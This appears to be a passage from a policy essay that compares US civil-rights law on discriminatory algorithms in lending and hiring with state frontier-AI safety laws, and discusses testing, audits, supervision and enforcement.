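The way engineers measure accuracy can also hide bias. If managers underrate women, the most "accurate" model is the one that best reproduces their ratings, and a model that treats women fairly will appear to perform worse. A rule against any loss of accuracy then protects the original bias, and an engineer can search thousands of models without asking whether the ratings were fair. Laufer and colleagues deliberately set this problem aside by taking the data and the prediction target as given, though they note that a plaintiff could challenge both.

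### Testing for race without knowing race

To test for a disparity, a company needs to know which applicants belong to which group. Having that information may lead someone to accuse the company of using race or sex in its decisions, but without it the company cannot tell whether its model discriminates. *Awareness in Practice* (2020), by Bogen, Rieke and Shazeda Ahmed, is about the tensions over access to this kind of data.

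Lenders partly get around this problem by estimating an applicant's race from surname and address, using a method that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) described in a 2014 paper. Interviewees told Black, Bogen and colleagues that the method was an industry standard. But because regulators accept the estimates, lenders have an incentive not to ask borrowers directly, and outside mortgages they generally don't know a borrower's race. They have no comparable method for most other characteristics, and one interviewee said that disability data was much harder to collect.

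Many lenders also keep demographic data away from the engineers who build their models. A separate team tests each model, and at some firms the engineers may not see the results. One interviewee described engineers who had to change a model without knowing what was wrong with it. Another lender gave its engineers a tool that estimates bias without revealing anyone's race, but limited how often they could use it. The lender feared that after 150 runs, the engineers would in effect be using demographic information. This limit restricts how thoroughly they can search for a fairer model.

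### A legal duty to search

Under current law, the claimant normally has to propose a less discriminatory alternative (LDA) after the company justifies its model. Black, Koepke and colleagues want the company to show, as part of that justification, that it made a reasonable search for an LDA before using the model. Developers already train many versions and compare their accuracy, so comparing their disparities as well adds little work. Rejected applicants rarely have the access they would need to make these comparisons. Black, Koepke and colleagues also argue that a company can hardly call its model "necessary" if a reasonable effort would have found an equally accurate and fairer one.

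If a company had found a fairer model and shelved it, the claimant could use that model as evidence. Courts would also have to examine how the company defines performance, because a narrow enough definition would rule out every alternative.

The proposal has some basis in earlier law. Soon after *Griggs*, a federal appeals court required employers to show that no acceptable alternative would serve the same purpose with less racial impact, and the 1978 guidelines expect employers to look for alternatives when they validate a test. But in 1991 Congress explicitly put the burden of showing an alternative on the claimant. The Department of Housing and Urban Development did the same for housing in 2013, reasoning that neither side should have to "prove a negative." A duty to search partly answers that concern, since the company has to prove only what it did to look for a better model, not that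 none exists.

Laufer and colleagues prove that finding the *least* discriminatory model is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it efficiently in every case. However, they also show that a company with full information about its applicants can efficiently find a model that is nearly the best. As long as the law requires a reasonable effort and not a perfect result, difficulty is a poor reason for a company not to search.

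Laufer and colleagues are equally wary of what claimants might propose. A claimant's expert could write a rule that approves exactly those people in the company's old data who repaid, and everyone in the later data on actual applicants. The rule would have perfect accuracy on the first dataset and no disparity on the second, but it would be useless for lending. They therefore want courts to ask how an alternative would probably perform on new applicants, not just how it scores on existing records.

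Black, Koepke and colleagues hoped that the EEOC and the CFPB would adopt the duty through guidance and examination manuals. Both agencies are now abandoning disparate impact, so courts and state governments are more likely to adopt the duty first.

### What lenders do when examiners are watching

Lenders have come closest to having such a duty. Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists from dozens of organizations. Every interviewee at an institution covered by fair-lending law described a team responsible for preventing discrimination. Nearly all believed they had to test their models, and they usually focused most on models that directly affected consumers, such as those that approve or price loans.

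Interviewees said that examinations drove this work more than private lawsuits did. One lawyer said their institution searched for alternatives mainly to "avoid an unpleasant fair lending exam" and would not review its models at all without the legal risk. This supports Upturn's view that technical fixes need outside scrutiny.

The quality of the work varied widely. Most interviewees said they mainly used drop-one analysis, although a few described building thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest of those that performed within 1% or 2% of the best. Many lenders avoided stronger methods because they feared that using race while building a model, even to reduce a disparity, would count as disparate treatment. Black, Bogen and colleagues think this fear is mistaken. Some firms avoided the legal risk they perceived by using demographic data only to choose among finished models.

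Lenders also tended to do little more than what examiners looked for. One engineer said firms tested mainly for race and sex because regulators seemed satisfied with that. One lawyer's institution often skipped statistical tests on models that used ordinary credit data, partly because it was unsure what it would change. Some interviewees wanted the CFPB to set a clear threshold for acceptable performance loss. But a fixed list of approved methods might have kept other firms from trying better ones.

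Even when the fair-lending team finds a better model, it can only advise. Executives may decide that the fairer model is not worth the cost, keep the original, and accept the legal risk. A duty to search for fairer models would not fix this on its own. Black, Koepke and colleagues propose that companies also be required to adopt the ones they find.

The interviewees were not a representative sample. Black, Bogen and colleagues recruited them partly through their own professional networks and spoke to nobody from smaller lenders or state regulators. People who do this work may also describe it generously, although many of the interviewees were quite critical.

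### Did lawsuits change who got a mortgage?

The interviews show what people think motivates lenders, but not whether more borrowers got loans. In a working paper that the Federal Reserve Board published without endorsing its conclusions, Maury and colleagues combined data on 39 mortgage-discrimination lawsuits with application records from 1991 to 2023. They compared the gap between Black and white denial rates in the four years before and after each lawsuit, using banks that had not been sued as a baseline and adjusting for factors such as income, loan size and city.

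At banks that were not sued, Black applicants' denial rate was about 9 percentage points higher than comparable white applicants'. At banks that were later sued, the gap was about 12 points, and it narrowed by 3.9 points after the lawsuit. The sued banks also sold a larger share of Black borrowers' loans to government-sponsored buyers such as Fannie Mae, which have strict credit standards. This suggests that the additional loans went to creditworthy people. The gap at competing banks in the same cities narrowed by about 1 point, though the evidence for that is weaker.

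One reason for caution is that the researchers had no credit scores. Another is that the gap at the sued banks widened sharply in the year before the lawsuit, after being smaller than at competing banks a year earlier, so part of the later improvement may be a return to normal. More seriously, the narrowing disappears when the researchers exclude banks that were also under formal orders from their supervisors. They suggest that those banks may have had the most room to improve, that lawsuits may work best alongside supervisory orders, or that too few cases remained to detect an effect.

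The study conflicts less with the interviews than it first appears to, because the interviewees were comparing examinations with private litigation, and only four of the 39 lawsuits were private class actions. The federal government brought 28 of them. Bank examiners often refer suspected violations to the Justice Department or the CFPB, and one lawyer said their team used news of settlements to argue for higher standards inside the company. Examinations and government lawsuits are parts of the same system, and neither study can separate their effects.

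Neither study can show that debiasing itself reduced discrimination. Black, Bogen and colleagues did not measure lending outcomes, and Maury and colleagues did not observe the banks' models. Settlements could require new branches, staff training or limits on loan officers' discretion, so a bank might have narrowed its gap without changing a model. Because both studies are about lending, it is also unclear how far their findings apply to employers, which face no comparable examinations.

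The system they describe has since weakened. According to the law firm Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026), staff cuts and new priorities at the CFPB effectively paused its large-scale supervision in 2025. The bureau also said it would no longer pursue bias assessments based only on statistical evidence, the kind that disparate impact tests produce. If the interviewees were right about what motivates lenders, many will now put less effort into finding fairer models.

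## How the civil-rights approach relates to AI safety and risk governance

While federal agencies were backing away from regulating lenders' models, California, New York and Illinois began passing laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, mainly to address the risk of catastrophe. This is risk-focused governance, in which a company must identify dangers in advance and explain how it will control them.

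### What the frontier-AI laws require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on September 29, 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill the year before. The law requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk, report critical safety incidents, and protect whistleblowers, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

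The law lets companies decide much of what goes into their safety plans. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis of an early draft that the bill set no specific standards for these plans and only required developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. That draft defined such risks as ones that would cause more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. To satisfy opponents, legislators dropped independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, according to a later committee analysis.

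New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act follow the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights reports in *Show Your Work* (2026) that New York's legislature originally passed an audit requirement, but it was dropped during months of negotiations in which the industry had heavy influence. Illinois kept its requirement. From 2028, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have followed their own frameworks.

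### How the two approaches differ

Suppose an Illinois employer screens applicants with software built on a frontier model. The state's employment law holds the employer responsible if the software has a discriminatory effect. The AI safety law requires the model's developer to plan for the possibility that the model helps someone build a weapon, but its definition of catastrophic risk doesn't cover how the model ranks job applicants.

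| | Civil-rights approach | Frontier-AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| Harm addressed | Unequal treatment, or unjustified unequal results, for a protected group | Mass casualties or property damage through weapons assistance, autonomous attacks or loss of control |
| Evidence required | Usually a measured disparity, or proof of intent | The developer's own assessment of dangers that may never have occurred |
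| Who is regulated | Mainly deployers, such as employers and lenders | Developers of the largest models |
| What triggers a duty | Making a covered decision, such as hiring or lending | Building a model with enough computing power, with heavier duties above a revenue threshold |
| Who can enforce it | Injured people as well as government agencies | In Illinois, only the attorney general |

Civil-rights work and AI safety governance rely on different evidence because they address different harms. An investigator can run a hiring model on thousands of applicants and count who passes. Lawmakers can't count catastrophes that haven't happened, so they have to act on warnings. In its findings for *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature cited advances in AI that "could pose potential catastrophic risk."

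Enforcement is the weakest part of the frontier laws. Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $3 million is 0.6% of that revenue. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complains that California will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. A rejected job applicant can sue without waiting for the attorney general, although *Mobley* shows how hard it can be to get the evidence.

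The civil-rights approach is more exposed to constitutional challenge than AI safety governance is. In *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, Banks, Charles and colleagues (2026) argue that the Supreme Court's increasingly colorblind reading of equal protection threatens even voluntary efforts to make AI racially fair, such as choosing a model because it narrows a racial gap. Testing whether a model can help build a weapon raises no comparable problem.

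### What Upturn and its allies said about risk-based rules

The reports Rieke co-wrote at Upturn do not address AI safety in the sense of preventing catastrophes. Upturn commented on risk-based rules in 2023 and 2024, after Rieke had left. During that time, the Biden administration was preparing and carrying out an executive order on AI.

In their August 2023 *Letter to the Biden-Harris Administration on their forthcoming AI Executive Order*, Upturn and four allied groups asked the White House to build on the government's existing AI Risk Management Framework and on voluntary commitments from AI companies. They complained, however, that many proposals for audits "often stop short of prescribing what should happen once discrimination is found." They wanted agencies to push companies to look for fairer models and adopt them. They also wanted a new Justice Department office to test algorithms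 for discrimination, much as the government has long sent undercover testers to landlords and lenders.

President Biden's order, issued that October, told federal civil-rights offices to discuss how they could use their powers against algorithmic discrimination. Upturn and nine other groups thought this was a start. In *Letter to DOJ re: AI Executive Order* (2024), they asked the agencies for a joint policy statement and for rules requiring companies to collect demographic data for testing.

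The order also led the Office of Management and Budget (2023), which oversees federal agencies, to propose guidance setting minimum practices for the government's own use of AI systems that affect people's rights or safety. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) describes a "rights-impacting" system as one that is a principal basis for decisions about matters such as housing, credit or employment, and a "safety-impacting" system as one that could significantly affect human life, the environment or critical infrastructure. Agencies would have to test rights-impacting systems for disparities between groups, address those that could lead to discrimination, and stop using a system if they could not adequately reduce the disparity.

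In its December 2023 comments, Upturn called this a "landmark effort" and used tax audits to show why it mattered. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not systematically record taxpayers' race, so researchers estimated it from names and locations. They found that models trained to predict whether someone had underpaid disproportionately selected Black and lower-income people, while models trained to predict the amount underpaid shifted audits toward people who were richer and more often white.

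A hypothetical example shows how the prediction target can matter this much. One taxpayer has a 60% chance of owing $500, and another has a 20% chance of owing $20,000. A model that predicts whether people owe anything ranks the first taxpayer higher. A model that predicts the expected amount owed ranks the second higher, because their expected amount is $4,000, compared with $300 for the first.

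This is analogous to what AI alignment researchers call a misspecified objective, where a system does what its designers asked but not what they wanted. Facebook's ad delivery may be another example, since software designed to seek clicks also skewed the audiences for job ads. The analogy is loose, though, because some of that skew came from advertising prices rather than the software's objective.

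Upturn worried most about the draft's exceptions. An agency's chief AI officer could waive a requirement if it would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations." Upturn warned that a broad reading of this exception would leave the rule with little effect. It wanted agencies to stop using any system they could not test, unless a specific law blocked the testing and no other method would work.

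The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2023), a large coalition of advocacy groups, argued that no definition of "safe and effective" is meaningful unless it explicitly includes non-discrimination. If so, having a separate category for rights matters less than ensuring that every safety review covers discrimination.

The Biden administration issued the final guidance in 2024 and kept both categories. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law noted that the guidance required agencies to mitigate bias and let the public opt out. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. In March, a coalition led by the ACLU urged the budget office to keep the guidance's protections, but the office replaced the guidance later that year.

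The new memo merges the two categories into one, "high-impact AI." Agencies must still test these systems before using them, document possible effects on civil rights, and offer people remedies or appeals. Langevin finds that agencies no longer have the specific duties to look for discrimination and reduce it in advance, or to offer an opt-out. Brookings's *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* stresses how much of the Biden-era structure survived, including the chief AI officers and the public inventories of AI systems. Both accounts are accurate, but what survived was mostly administrative, and the memo dropped the duty Upturn cared about most, testing for discrimination. It could have merged the categories and still required that testing for every high-impact system.

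Langevin also considers the new waiver rule more permissive than the old one. But the phrase she points to, "an unacceptable impediment," was already in the 2023 draft, and Upturn objected to it then. Compliance was also poor before the change. Langevin cites a 2023 study that could verify fewer than 40% of the actions required by key federal AI policies.

### The 2026 coalition letter

With federal protections shrinking, the Leadership Conference and 29 other organizations wrote on July 16, 2026, to a House Democratic commission that is considering AI legislation. Upturn did not sign the *Civil Rights Letter to House Democratic AI Commission* (2026), but many of the letter's demands resemble Upturn's. The groups want mandatory bias testing, including independent audits, and a right for injured people to sue. They also oppose any federal law that would override state protections.

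The groups' most important demand is that AI legislation make developers, as well as deployers, liable for disparate impact. Vendors could no longer avoid responsibility by saying they are not employers. The groups argue that if victims had to prove intent, companies would benefit from knowing as little as possible about their own systems. They compare requiring proof of intent to letting a manufacturer escape liability for a dangerous product because it meant no harm.

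That comparison treats discrimination as a safety problem. The two camps also overlap, since Americans for Responsible Innovation, which criticized SB 53's enforcement, signed the letter. But the letter deals with jobs, loans, housing and privacy, and its proposed audits would check for disparities in fields such as credit and healthcare. A model could pass those audits without being tested for whether it could help someone build a weapon.

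### Bogen's lesson for AI safety plans

Miranda Bogen, a former co-author of Rieke's who is now at the technology-policy group Center for Democracy & Technology, has drawn the most direct connection between the two fields. In *(Un)supervised*, a 2026 essay in the newsletter *Elicitation*, she observes that many researchers and advocates want companies to test models before release. They assume the results will push companies to reduce risks and so prevent harm. Fair lending is a useful test of that assumption because banks have worked under such a system for decades.

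Bogen's first conclusion from the interviews with lenders is that inspection motivates testing, because regulators can show up and "ask for receipts." Bogen had not seen this kind of supervision in any AI framework and thought it deserved a closer look.

But inspection did not necessarily change which models a lender used, and staff put much of their effort into paperwork to justify disparities to examiners. Bogen writes that when companies could define their own tests and explain away the results, the best of them developed better methods, but at worst their elaborate procedures became "compliance theater." The outcome often depended on how hard individual employees were willing to fight inside their companies.

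Regulators sometimes made this worse. Once they seemed comfortable with a method, compliance teams had reason to keep using it even after evidence showed it worked poorly, because proposing a better one took effort and could invite more scrutiny. Bogen also concedes that nobody knows how much discrimination there would have been without supervision, though it might have been far worse.

Bogen applies these lessons to laws that require companies to write AI safety plans and follow them. Such laws are better than relying on goodwill, but Illinois's audits show why supporters should be realistic about what they achieve. If a developer promises to run a weak test for dangerous capabilities, the auditor can confirm that the developer ran it, but the test will still be weak. An inspector with authority to question the test itself could do more, but the lending evidence suggests that inspectors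 may also settle for good documentation.

Giving inspectors more power creates a different danger, because a government that can order changes to a model for safety might also use that power to control the model's political output. Bogen thinks the dismantling of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has left consumers far worse off, but also warns that greater government oversight of AI could go "terribly awry." Bogen points to recent events around Mythos, an Anthropic model, and to demands that AI models follow skewed definitions of political neutrality.

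Black and colleagues add that the bureau needed only a memo to effectively stop reviewing lenders for disparate impact. Supervision is also confidential, which may encourage companies to be candid with examiners but makes it hard for outsiders to notice when examiners become too lenient. The frameworks published under the frontier laws have an advantage here because anyone can read them and criticize a weak promise.

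### The safety-side reply

A supporter of the frontier laws could answer that discrimination law is a poor model for catastrophic risk because it mostly corrects or compensates for harm that someone can already measure. A court can order an employer to hire a rejected applicant or pay her lost wages, but no court could reverse a pandemic and no company could afford to compensate for one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the underlying argument in *Existential Risks* (2002), though he did not discuss discrimination. He wrote that people cannot handle threats to humanity's survival by waiting to see what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it, because they may not get a second chance.

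This argument is strong against relying on lawsuits but weaker against what Upturn and Bogen propose. A duty to search for a fairer model applies before anyone is rejected, and bank examiners do not wait for a borrower to complain. Both measures are preventive, as the frontier laws are meant to be.

An inspector would find it harder to tell whether a dangerous model is safe enough than to detect a large disparity in lending, which a test on a few thousand applicants can reveal. Rare failures take far more tests to rule out. If a developer runs 1,000 independent tests and sees no dangerous failure, it can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. At that rate, a million similar uses could produce about 3,000 failures. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million with the same confidence would take about three million tests without a failure, and those tests would have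 to resemble real use.

Inspectors could still check whether a developer ran its tests honestly, acted on bad results and kept its safeguards working, but they could not certify that a risk is very low from test results alone. A safety regulator would therefore need to examine the developer's reasoning about how a model might fail, and have enough expertise of its own to challenge it.
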